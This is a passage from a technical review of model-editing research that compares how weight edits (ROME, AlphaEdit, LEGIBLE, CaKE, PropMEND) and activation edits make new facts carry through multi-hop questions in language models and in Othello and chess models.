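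The edit also should not have led the model to give Venice as Euler's birthplace. Opera is associated with Italy, but a person's profession does not determine where he was born. Hernandez and colleagues measured such associations with common nouns. For example, they gave an olive the attribute "made of metal" and checked whether related features such as "shiny" became more probable. The probability of related features rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points when the prompt stated the attribute. The probability of unrelated features hardly changed.

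REMEDI's training had rewarded this apparent propagation. Each training example supplied one feature and raised the probability of another that people often list for the same things. The test used new pairs of features but required the same kind of inference. Features that often occur together also needn't imply one another, so we can't tell from this result whether REMEDI would help with chains of facts.

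Another of their experiments bears on whether it matters that Othello-GPT gets its information from the prompt. They gave GPT-J a sentence from someone's biography and had it pick that person's occupation from 28 options. It was right 55% of the time, and 71% after REMEDI added the information from the same sentence to the vector for the person's name. Without the biography in the prompt, REMEDI raised accuracy from 5% to 66%. They had trained this editor only on prompts without a biography, so its success with both kinds of prompt suggests that GPT-J represents facts from the prompt and facts from training in similar ways. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the edit worked without a biography, but with one it raised accuracy only from 71% to 72%.

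### Stating the new fact in the prompt

Adding a sentence to the prompt also changes the activations for one run without changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues used this as a baseline on RippleEdits, starting each prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. For edits to random subjects, it averaged 81.0% in GPT-NeoX and 82.5% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, compared with 58.3% and 48.7% for ROME. Across all three groups of edits, it led by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and 29 points in LLaMA.

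Putting the edited fact in the prompt did not always work better than editing the weights. For facts recently added to Wikidata, GPT-NeoX with the prompt correctly answered only 29.0% of compositional questions that put the edited fact first, compared with 54.3% after ROME edits. With the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 86.1% of compositional questions about popular subjects when the edited fact came first and 65.6% when it came last, but it scored only 31.0% on logical generalisation, which includes questions like whose sibling Nicholas Carminowe is. Cohen and colleagues also read some of LLaMA's wrong answers. With the prompt, 71% of these gave no real answer and only 11% gave the original answer. After ROME edits, 45% gave no real answer.

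For longer chains, the result depends heavily on the model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, tested prompts on MQuAKE questions about invented changes. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| New fact in the prompt | 67.2 | 20.6 |
| New fact and "Think step by step" | 59.3 | 20.0 |
| New fact and five worked examples | 81.7 | 87.3 |

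The worked examples spell out each intermediate fact, so the model can write out the bridge entity before it retrieves the next fact. Zhao, Yang and colleagues also took these examples from MQuAKE itself, so they closely match the test. And when the edited fact comes last in a chain, a prompt that states it already contains the answer. The high scores show that a model can use a new fact when the prompt states it and provides a pattern to follow, but not that it can chain facts without writing out the steps.

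### Sending a vector back to an earlier layer

An activation edit can also add no new information. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, gave unedited models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to find out when a model identifies John Lennon and when it identifies Yoko Ono. They read a vector by copying it into a separate prompt that leads the model to name and describe what the vector represents.

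In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 40 layers, they first decoded the bridge entity at about layer 8 on average, at the last token of "Imagine", and the final answer at about layer 17, at the end of the prompt. These averages include only questions that the model answered correctly and for which the decoding worked. For the bridge entity, it worked about half the time.

The main evidence in "Hopping Too Late" that models hop too late comes from back-patching, which copies vectors from later layers into earlier ones. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. That figure is an upper bound, since it counts an answer as corrected if any of the hundreds of possible pairs of layers works. A researcher who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which pair to choose.

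Other evidence that lateness causes the failures is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average for wrong answers than for right ones, usually by a layer or two, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

### The layers that read the bridge

A fact learned by fine-tuning could fail for a related reason if, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, its representation works for outputting a name but not for a second lookup. Shi tested this in Qwen2.5 and in versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

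Shi fine-tuned each model on one new fact at a time, using a statement of the fact and six paraphrases. The models were then asked 213 two-hop questions whose first hop is the edited fact. In one case, the edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, and the question asks for the official language of her country of citizenship. The right answer is Latvian, but the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 answered "Latvia". In between a quarter and just over half of the errors, the model gave the bridge entity as its answer, as Qwen2.5 did here.

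The question never names the country, so later tokens have to read it from the vector at the bridge position, which is the last token of the phrase describing the country. To find out which layers do this, Shi took vectors that represent known entities, such as the one at the token "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia". Shi inserted these vectors at the bridge position in unedited models, one layer at a time, using chains outside the test set.

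In Qwen2.5, making the insertion between layers 2 and 10 raised accuracy from 6% to about 20%. Accuracy was 34% when the question named the entity. Insertions at later layers helped less and less, so the second lookup evidently starts to use the bridge entity in the early or middle layers.

Shi blocked all attention to the bridge position from a chosen layer onwards to find where the second lookup stops reading it. When the block began at layer 22 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers, the model still correctly answered 86% of the questions it had previously got right, and when it began at layer 24, 99%. The second lookup therefore finishes reading the bridge at about layer 24 in Qwen2.5. The corresponding layers are 18 in Llama 3 and 26 in Qwen3.

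Even blocks that began in the early layers removed only 40 to 48% of the correct answers. The model must have reached the rest another way, such as through a shortcut or information that had already left the bridge position.

### Putting the new country in place

Shi then compared the vector at the bridge position with the vectors for the old and new entities. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, where the reading ends, it was closer to the new entity in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards, although fine-tuned models could state the new fact 97 to 100% of the time. So the bridge vector was usually still closer to the old entity at that layer. The result is less clear in earlier layers, since the bridge was closer to the new entity in about half of the layers that read it.

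In the decisive test, Shi edited an activation, replacing the vector at the bridge position, at one of these layers, with the unedited model's vector for the new entity. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% across several fine-tuning methods. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The table shows the results for questions phrased as sentences to complete.

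| | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 51% | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned model, with the new entity's vector | 54–55% | 35–45% | 45–51% |
| Unedited model, with the new entity's vector | 68% | 57% | 58% |

This is the closest equivalent in a language model to flipping a disc. The researcher changes one vector to represent Latvia instead of Russia, and the model then uses its own unedited knowledge of Latvia's language. The last row, which involves no weight edit, has the best results. Shi concludes that fine-tuning damages only the bridge and leaves the second lookup intact. But the gap of about 13 points between the last two rows for Qwen2.5 suggests that fine-tuning also does some harm elsewhere.

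The edit still worked much less well than in Othello. Without the edit, the models correctly answered 86 to 91% of direct questions about the second facts, but with the right vector inserted, they correctly answered at most 68% of the two-hop questions. The test also covers only the second half of a two-hop question, because the inserted vector gives the model the result of the first lookup.

### Training the weights to produce the right activation

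If the right activation at the bridge is enough to improve the answers, a weight edit should improve them too when it produces that activation. ROME already works in this order, since it first finds a vector and then changes the weights to produce it. But ROME chooses the vector that makes the model output the new object, while Shi's method, LEGIBLE, takes its target from the way the unedited model represents the new object when it reads the name. For a new object $o$, the target at layer $t$ is

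$$e_t(o) = h_t^{\theta_0}(\text{“This is about } o\text{”})$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before the edit and $h_t$ is the activation at the last token of $o$. If $d(s)$ is a phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", the added loss measures how far the edited model's activation for this phrase is from the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

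The layer $t$ is the one where the second lookup finishes reading the bridge, so 24 for Qwen2.5. A similar term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, penalises changes to the bridge for three other subjects with the same relation. This helps to prevent an edit to one person's citizenship from changing everyone else's. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}})$$

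where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the text of the new fact and $w$ is 3. The training text contains no two-hop questions. The next table gives accuracy on the 213 test questions. The scores are a little higher than before because Shi now counts an answer as right if the model gives it to either of two forms of the question.

| | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
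| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The scores depend heavily on the target vector. When Shi changed only the target, to the vector that directly makes the model output the new word, the scores fell to 22–23%, compared with 15–23% for an unrelated entity. But a vector from a prompt where the model was about to copy the new name worked fairly well (67% in Qwen2.5). A vector that leads the model to output a name can therefore also serve as a bridge, provided it represents the entity in a form the later layers can use.

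A model does better with a fact it has just learned than with one from pretraining. To investigate this, Shi restored the true facts in Qwen2.5 and trained on them with LEGIBLE, which added no information. Accuracy on the original chains rose from 54% to 67%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 46%. Many facts from pretraining apparently lack a suitable bridge too, which supports the view that failures to chain facts are often a problem of access.

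Shi found no general correction for these facts. On questions about where an author died, inserting the author's vector raised accuracy from 27% to 39%. Shi fitted a linear map to produce these vectors for half of the authors, but it didn't help with the other half. In Othello, by contrast, adding the same direction makes a given disc "mine" in every game.

LEGIBLE's advantage held up in several other tests. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE scored 78%, compared with 61% for the model's own facts and 38% for fine-tuning. On the chains that Balesni and colleagues built from invented people and real second facts, Llama 3 scored 49% with LEGIBLE, 17% with fine-tuning, and 67% when the question named the real entity. LEGIBLE also scored 69% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when the question contained none of the phrases used in training, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain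 the gain.

A stricter scoring rule, which rejected any answer that also named the bridge or the old answer, lowered every figure. Under this rule, LEGIBLE scored 50% in the smaller Qwen2.5, the model's own facts 35%, and fine-tuning 15%. Editing also damaged other facts. Of the questions the model could previously answer about other subjects with the same relation, it still answered 66% correctly after a LEGIBLE edit and 42% after fine-tuning.

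All this evidence comes from one preprint by a single author, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, whereas several groups have obtained similar results with Othello. The method also requires an entity that the model has already learned well enough to represent when it processes the name. It isn't obvious how to add a person or place that wasn't in its training data.

### AlphaEdit and subjects the question doesn't name

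AlphaEdit's results in the table complicate the usual view of locate-and-edit methods. AlphaEdit nearly matched the models' own ability to chain facts, although nothing in the method refers to the bridge. It also preserved 93 to 99% of the facts about other subjects with the same relation.

The bridge vectors offer an explanation. After AlphaEdit edited Qwen2.5, the bridge was closer to the new entity in 68% of the layers that read it, a larger share than after fine-tuning. AlphaEdit changes early MLP blocks at the subject's name, so when the model processes "Lipnitskaya", the new country enters the residual stream early enough for the second lookup.

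The results were very different when the edited fact came second. Suppose an edit changes Latvia's official language, and the question is still about the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship. The edited fact's subject is now Latvia, which the question doesn't name. AlphaEdit scored between 2 and 12% on questions with an edited second fact, whether or not the first fact had also changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-J with PMET, whose early-layer edits also depend on the subject's name.

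Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. It did badly when the edited fact came first but scored 81 to 89% when the answer was the new object itself. Some of that success may come from giving the new object too readily, because fine-tuned models also gave wrong answers to most of the questions they had previously answered correctly about other subjects with the same relation.

An activation edit avoids the problem of unnamed subjects because the researcher supplies the missing information. For every question, Shi had to know which token ends the description of the bridge and which entity belongs there. A weight edit is made without this information about each question. It has to take effect wherever the subject matters, including in questions that only describe it, without changing the answers to other prompts.

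## Editing weights in small transformers with known rules

Weight edits in language models might fail because the methods are poor, or because nobody has a full list of the facts in such a model and what follows from them. Training a small transformer on an invented world removes the second difficulty, because the researchers write every fact themselves. They therefore know what the model saw in training and can work out what each fact implies.

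Two groups have edited the weights of small transformers with known rules. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied how an edit disturbs the facts around it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compared an edited model with an exact calculation of what it should conclude.

### Facts arranged in circles

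Nishi and colleagues invented a world of 2,048 entities, which are just numbers. They arranged the entities in three circles, each in a different random order. On each circle, eight relations link an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in both directions. That makes 24 facts about each entity and 49,152 in total.

They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. Each walk lists an entity, a relation, the entity it leads to, another relation, and so on. For some pairs of neighbours, they left one direction out of the training text, so the text might include that B follows A clockwise but not that A follows B anticlockwise. The model answered 94 to 99% of questions about the missing facts correctly, about the same as for facts in the training text. It also answered 79 to 94% of new two-step questions correctly.

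This model can therefore reverse and chain its facts, which language models often fail to do. When the researchers plotted its activations for every entity with the same relation, the points formed a ring in the same order as the entities on the circle. The ring resembles the board in Othello-GPT because many answers depend on one orderly structure. However, the ring reflects facts learned in training, while the board reflects moves in the prompt.

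### One edit, thousands of lost facts

Nishi and colleagues used ROME to change one fact at a time in the first layer's MLP block. Each edit replaced the right neighbour with an entity one to four steps away from it on the circle, and they tried 25 edits at each distance. To measure how much an edit distorted the ring, they computed

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}$$

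$D_\varnothing$ holds the distances between the representations of every pair of entities before the edit, and $D_*$ holds the corresponding distances after it. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 0 means every distance stayed the same.

On circles unrelated to the edit, ROME's average score was 1.84 for a one-step edit, 21.89 for two steps and 28.68 for four. The researchers call this representation shattering because the ring in their plots breaks up. The table shows how much the model's recall of facts on those circles changed, in percentage points.

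| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

ROME's formula may explain why distance matters. An edit changes the block's output for every other key in proportion to $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the new value and the old one. If neighbours on a circle have similar values, a one-step edit needs only a small change and has little effect on other entities. These side effects may be unusually bad in this model, which represents 2,048 entities with vectors of only 24 numbers.

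Nishi and colleagues conclude that distortion grows with distance for all four methods. Their figures show a jump between one step and two, but after that only ROME's distortion keeps rising steadily, while PMET's stays at about 6. Distortion also only imperfectly predicts the loss of accuracy. PMET's four-step edits distorted the ring less than a quarter as much as ROME's but reduced accuracy by two-thirds as much.

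The researchers also looked for the effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose activations for the months of the year form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements, such as "eight months after January is August" (the correct answer is September). When they made the answers wrong by two or three months instead of one, the ring lost more of its shape and the model's score on a general reasoning test fell further. They found the same distortion in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. These declines were gradual, unlike the collapse that a single edit could cause in the small model.

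### Two ways to repair a circle

A circle shows how hard it can be to say what an edit should change. Suppose part of it runs Z, A, B, C, D, and an edit makes C the entity that follows A. There are at least two ways to make the rest of the circle agree:

- Swap B and C, which gives Z, A, C, B, D.
- Swap A and B, which gives Z, B, A, C, D.

Both orders satisfy the edit, and each changes 30 facts on that circle, including the edited one. But they differ in what comes before A, and the edit gives no reason to prefer either order.

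Nishi and colleagues avoid the choice by testing the edited model on the original facts. Their scores therefore measure damage and don't show whether the edit reached the facts that should change. Still, a consistent repair would change only a few dozen of the 49,152 facts, all on one circle, so correct updating can't explain a loss of 67 points on other circles.

They also corrected facts that the model had learned wrongly. Each corrected fact agrees with the rest of its circle, and no other right answer should change. ROME still lowered recall on unrelated circles by 21.8 points on average, compared with 6.5 for MEMIT, 3.8 for AlphaEdit and 2.0 for PMET, so contradictory new facts can't be the only cause of the damage.

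Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary facts are often as ambiguous as the broken circle. If a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian, or both be from another country. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, several other addresses seem about equally likely. Philosophers have studied this problem, called belief revision, for decades but have no accepted theory of which old beliefs a person should give up.

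Other edits have consequences that nobody can list. If the moon were made of cheese, either the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese or someone lied about the samples. Many consequences are also only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without context or a source, so it isn't clear how much it should count against everything else the model has learned. Hase and colleagues add that a model trained on text by many authors may imitate different people in different contexts, in which case a researcher wouldn't know whose belief the edit is meant to change.

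Othello has none of these problems, because the board determines which moves are legal. The correct result of a fact edit is therefore less definite than that of a board edit, but this excuses only some of the failures of fact edits. In MQuAKE's chains, certain triples change and all the others stay the same, so the correct answer is fixed by convention. A model that says Spain's capital is Hartford and then names Madrid as the capital of Barcelona's country has failed by any reasonable standard.

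### Comparing an edited model with an exact answer

To create a case where the right response to an edit is known exactly, Hase and colleagues used people, places and other entities from Wikidata to build a world in which some facts make others more likely. For instance, where someone studied affects their probable occupation, and their place of birth affects their probable citizenship. They generated 204 million tokens of text about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on it. The transformer memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 underlying facts.

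They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. A Bayesian model starts with a probability for every possible answer and revises it by fixed rules as evidence comes in. For a person $s$, the probability of an occupation $o_d$ is

$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Here $r_d$ is the relation "occupation", $r_u$ is "educated at", and the sum runs over every school $o_u$ the person might have attended. The first factor is how common the occupation is among people from that school, and the second is the probability that this person went there. An edit counts as new evidence about the school, and the formula then gives the exact probability each occupation should have afterwards.

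To edit the transformer, the researchers trained a rank-one addition to the second weight matrix of its MLP blocks. This addition resembles a ROME update in form, but they found it through ordinary training. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. The Bayesian model's most likely occupation for her then changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer's probabilities did not change to match.

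The table shows how often the transformer agreed with the Bayesian model when an edit should have changed a second fact about the same subject.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that depends on it | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% | 90% |
| Dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits had almost no effect on other subjects, but they also failed to propagate. In Nishi and colleagues' model, by contrast, most edits damaged facts everywhere. The models and editing methods differ too much to tell what caused the different results.

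The 1% needs careful reading because the transformer could predict Coates's occupation without learning anything about schools. Hase and colleagues generated the text so that her occupation depends only on her school, as it does in the Bayesian model, but the text also states her occupation directly. A person who had read many times that Coates was a producer would probably still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere.

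We would therefore expect this result if the transformer stored the two facts separately. The result doesn't show what a weight edit would do in a model that had to infer the occupation from the school. To test this, one could leave some people's occupations out of the training text, check that the model infers them from the school, and then edit the school.

### No lasting edit of a game board

Neither experiment edits a board, and no one seems to have published an attempt to apply ROME or a similar weight edit to an Othello or chess model. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) suggests one reason. Most editing research deals with facts because they are the easiest case to study, with a clear thing to change, a target output and established tests.

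In chess, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) comes close to editing weights. It locates the weight changes that reinforcement learning (training by reward) made in a chess-reasoning model. These changes lie mostly in the MLP blocks and follow a small number of directions. The next experiment would be to copy them into the model as it was before reinforcement learning and see whether it makes more legal moves, but the paper leaves this to future work.

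Researchers have also switched off parts of Othello models. Doing this on every input has the same effect as deleting weights. When Chawla and colleagues switched off the circuit that tracks which of two games is in progress, the share of probability on legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. The share on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. Switching off a circuit removes an ability but doesn't write a new state or rule into the network.

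### A pawn missing from every game

A board edit and a fact edit can both take the form of a vector $\delta$ added to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + g\,\delta$$

The number $g$ is the strength of the edit on a particular input. For a board edit, the researcher chooses one position in one game, sets $g$ to 1 there, and leaves it at 0 everywhere else. The edit doesn't need a trigger because the researcher decides when it happens.

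ROME has to compute $g$ from the input, using the overlap between the current key and the subject's key. It has to make $g$ equal to 1 for the subject and keep it close to 0 elsewhere, and *CoRect* (2026) describes these two objectives as conflicting. But a fact should hold for every wording of its subject. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower, $g$ should stay at 0 for the Louvre but also be 1 for "the Iron Lady" and for a description that never names the tower, even if their keys look nothing like the original key.

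Karvonen points out that a researcher can make an activation edit lasting by adding the vector to the bias of an MLP block, a constant that the block adds to its output on every input. He applied the vector for playing strength this way. That works because strength should stay the same throughout a game, so $g$ can be 1 at every character. The contents of a square, however, change during a game.

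If a researcher used the bias to delete White's pawn on C2, the edit would apply to every game, including those where the pawn is still there. In Karvonen's larger model, deleting a piece for a single prediction led the model to choose a move that was illegal on the real board about one time in seven. He had chosen pieces the model was about to move, so the average rate might be lower in other positions. But for a lasting edit, these illegal moves would count as errors, because the edit was not meant to change other games.

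In games where the pawn had already left C2, the bias would subtract a pawn that wasn't there. This might have little effect on how the model represents C2, but it could still blur its representation of White's other pawns, as Karvonen's edit did in one position.

The bias may also fail on Black's turns. The vector stands for "my pawn on C2", where "my" refers to the player about to move, so on Black's turns White's pawn is "yours". If the network uses the same direction for both players, the bias would remove White's pawn on White's turns but leave it in place on Black's. Karvonen trained separate probes for the two players' moves, so it isn't certain that the network uses one direction for both.

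To avoid all this, the edit would need a trigger, as a fact edit does, so that it applies only when White is to move, the pawn is on C2, and the game is one the researcher had in mind.

The trigger can also cause problems when the weights don't change. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) edits facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 by transforming the final activation, and keeps the edit in force for later prompts. The edit takes effect only if the prompt's representation lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the average representation of sample prompts about the fact. In a test on 150 CounterFact edits, a larger $\epsilon$ applied the edits to more paraphrases but also changed more answers to unrelated prompts. The difficulty therefore comes from making an edit last, whether it acts on weights or activations.

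### Four combinations of model and edit

The table brings together the evidence for games and language models.

| | Activation edit, one run | Weight edit, every run |
|---|---|---|
| Othello or chess model | Flipping a disc left about 0.1 errors, against a null baseline of 2.7. Deleting a chess piece gave 92.0% legal moves, against 40.5%. | No lasting board edits. Researchers have only switched parts off. |
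| Language model | Replacing a beaker's vectors gave 75.4% possible instructions in T5. Inserting the right bridge entity gave 57–68% on two-hop questions. | ROME gave 7.4% on MQuAKE. In newer models, AlphaEdit gave 46–53% when the edited fact came first and 2–12% when it came second. |

The top right cell has the least evidence. The models trained on circles and on Wikidata entities partly fill it because they are small and have known rules, but they store facts rather than track a changing state. Their results show that weight edits can fail even when the model is small and the rules of its world are known exactly.

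Activation edits in small models can fail too. Brodjian and colleagues trained a transformer of Othello-GPT's size on Rayworld, in which two discs move at constant speed and the network receives each moment as a single row of pixels. Probes could decode the discs' positions well, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't make the network's predictions match the new positions. Editing did work when the researchers learned a map from positions to activations and replaced one layer's activations with the map's output. A failed edit may therefore only mean that the researcher changed the activations in the wrong way.

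### How much permanence can explain

Permanence fully explains one difference between the two kinds of edit. ROME damages facts about neighbouring subjects, but the Othello scores show no comparable damage. Those scores would probably be worse if each edit stayed in force for thousands of other games.

It also explains many of the failures when the edited fact comes second in a chain, because a lasting edit then has to take effect for a subject that the question doesn't name.

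In Shi's tests on Qwen2.5, when two-hop questions named the subject, LEGIBLE's permanent weight edits scored about as well as temporarily inserting the right vector by hand, so permanence alone evidently doesn't stop a fact from carrying through.

Other failures remain even when the edit lasts for only one run. REMEDI's activation edits changed other facts about the same subject roughly as much as ROME's edits did. Models missed many two-hop questions even with the right bridge entity in place. Hase and colleagues' dependent questions named the edited person, so an unnamed subject can't explain the 1% either.

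A lasting edit of an Othello model would give a much better estimate. A researcher could choose one opening and change the weights so that the network treats a certain disc as flipped in every game that begins that way. The network's predictions of legal moves later in those games would show whether the edit propagates, and its predictions in games with other openings would show whether the edit stays local. Other orders of the same opening moves that lead to the same board could serve as paraphrases. If such edits failed as often as fact edits do, permanence would explain much more of the gap than the present evidence suggests.

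## Training methods that make a new fact spread

Most of the weight edits described so far teach a model a single statement, sometimes with a few paraphrases. In ordinary training, an important fact appears in many documents, most of which are about something else. Edited facts may therefore spread poorly because the edits give the model so little to learn from, not because they change its weights.

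Researchers have tried to make new facts spread by giving the model practice questions, by learning a better way to compute the update, and by generating thousands of documents written as if the fact were true.

### Practice questions

CaKE, a 2025 editing method by Yao, Fang and colleagues, uses another language model to write practice questions for each edit. The questions are meant to exercise the parts of the network that chain facts together. CaKE then fine-tunes the model being edited with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

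When Zhao, He and colleagues tested CaKE on MQuAKE with GPT-J, the model answered 56.3% of the chained questions correctly, compared with 23.2% after ROME edits and 9.8% after LoRA training without the practice questions. Some of this gain probably comes from better recall of the edited facts, since GPT-J learned 85.3% of them with CaKE and 52.5% with ROME.

But a model can get many MQuAKE questions right just by repeating the new object, including 241 of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5. So Shi also scored CaKE on the 213 questions used to test LEGIBLE, which ask for a different fact about the new object. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

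| | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, fine-tuning | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Ordinary test, CaKE | 75 | 75 | 73 |
| Answer is not the new object, fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Answer is not the new object, CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |

On the harder questions, CaKE did no better than plain fine-tuning. Shi concludes that CaKE's advantage comes entirely from questions whose answers were already in its training text.

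The activations support this. At the layer where Qwen2.5 finishes reading the bridge entity, the bridge was closer to the new entity in only 37% of questions after CaKE, about the same as after plain fine-tuning. When Shi trained on CaKE's data with LEGIBLE's extra loss, which corrects the bridge, scores on the harder questions rose to 57–64%. Shi was promoting a rival method, but the comparison used CaKE's own training data and settings.

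### Learning from a copy that has read the story

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, also use practice questions, but the model learns the answers from a copy of itself:

1. Another language model writes a short news story in which the new fact is true.
2. The original model writes 30 to 60 questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. A filter removes any that can do without it.
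3. A copy of the model, called the teacher, answers the questions with the story in its prompt.
4. A second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers. The researchers remove the story from its prompt 90% of the time.

For a question $q$, a story $c$ and a response $r$, training minimises the difference between the two copies' probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

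where $\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights and $\theta'$ for the student's. One of their edits makes Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam. A practice question then asks which currency people use in the country where the winner of the 1964 Nobel Peace Prize is a citizen. The question doesn't name King, so the student also practises using the fact when it has only a description of the subject. Locate-and-edit methods often fail in this situation.

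The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MQuAKE, with the model answering directly. Before any edit, it scored 96.5% on neighbouring facts.

| Method | Edited facts | Chained questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 17.6 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 23.7 | 52.7 |
| Self-distillation on direct questions | 99.8 | 36.0 | 61.2 |
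| Self-distillation on chained questions | 98.6 | 89.0 | 83.3 |

The last two rows use the same teacher and student method and differ only in the practice questions, so the very large difference between their results comes from practice at using the fact. This practice also did less damage to neighbouring facts.

The 89.0% may overstate how much the student infers. The practice questions about King also cover Vietnam's capital and official language, which a benchmark is likely to test. Gao and colleagues still got good results when they reworded the test questions, but a reworded question can have an answer that was already in the student's practice questions.

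ReCoE, a dataset that requires a model to compare, count or sort things using the edited facts, is probably a fairer test. The gain there is smaller but still substantial. Training on chained questions gave 78.9%, compared with 65.5% for training on direct questions and 41.8% for AlphaEdit.

When the researchers replaced the story with a bare statement of the fact, recall and chaining both got worse. The teacher's written reasoning suggests why, since it sometimes included a remark that the teacher had to accept the user's fact even though the fact conflicted with reality. A student trained on such reasoning learns to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

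When the student had learned only from the teacher's final answers, writing out its reasoning at test time lowered its score on chained MQuAKE questions from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case, the student recalled the inserted fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional and went back to what it knew before. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well raised the score to 83.0%. The problem didn't arise with realistic changes, such as a new chief executive.

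Shi got much weaker results from self-distillation, scoring 34 to 38% on questions whose answer is not the new object. But Shi used only about five practice questions per edit and models about a quarter the size, so this wasn't a test of the full method.

### Learning how to update the weights

With practice questions, somebody has to produce new training material for every fact. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, do the practice in advance. Their method builds on MEND, the editor that passes gradients through a separate network, called a hypernetwork. For a text $f$ that states the fact, the new weights are

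$$\tilde{W} = W + g_\phi\big(\nabla_W L(f)\big)$$

where $L(f)$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the text and $g_\phi$ is the hypernetwork. MEND trains $g_\phi$ so that the updated model answers paraphrases of the fact correctly. PropMEND instead uses questions $q_i$ about the fact's consequences, with answers $a_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i \mid q_i) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\tilde{W}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

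Here $P$ is the number of questions, $c$ sets their weight, and the second term penalises changes to the model's answer to an unrelated question $x$. After this training, the hypernetwork can edit the model given only the text of a new fact.

The researchers first tried PropMEND on RippleEdits with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The edits contained the answers to 1,373 of the 2,959 questions they should affect. Ordinary training on the new fact raised accuracy on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered it on the others from 9.2% to 7.8%. PropMEND raised accuracy on the others to 22.4%, compared with 12.7% for MEMIT. Stating the fact in the prompt also gave only 22.4%, perhaps because many questions concern obscure people and places that the model knows little about.

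They then built a test in which each new text links an invented person or company to well-known things. One text describes Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, worked in South Korea and retired to China. The model has to answer questions such as what currency is used in the country where Jacobson was born. Some questions involve real entities absent from the hypernetwork's training, some involve relations absent from it (such as "currency of"), and some involve both. The table gives accuracy for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

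| Entities and relations | Unedited | MEMIT | PropMEND | PropMEND, scaled up | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in training | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
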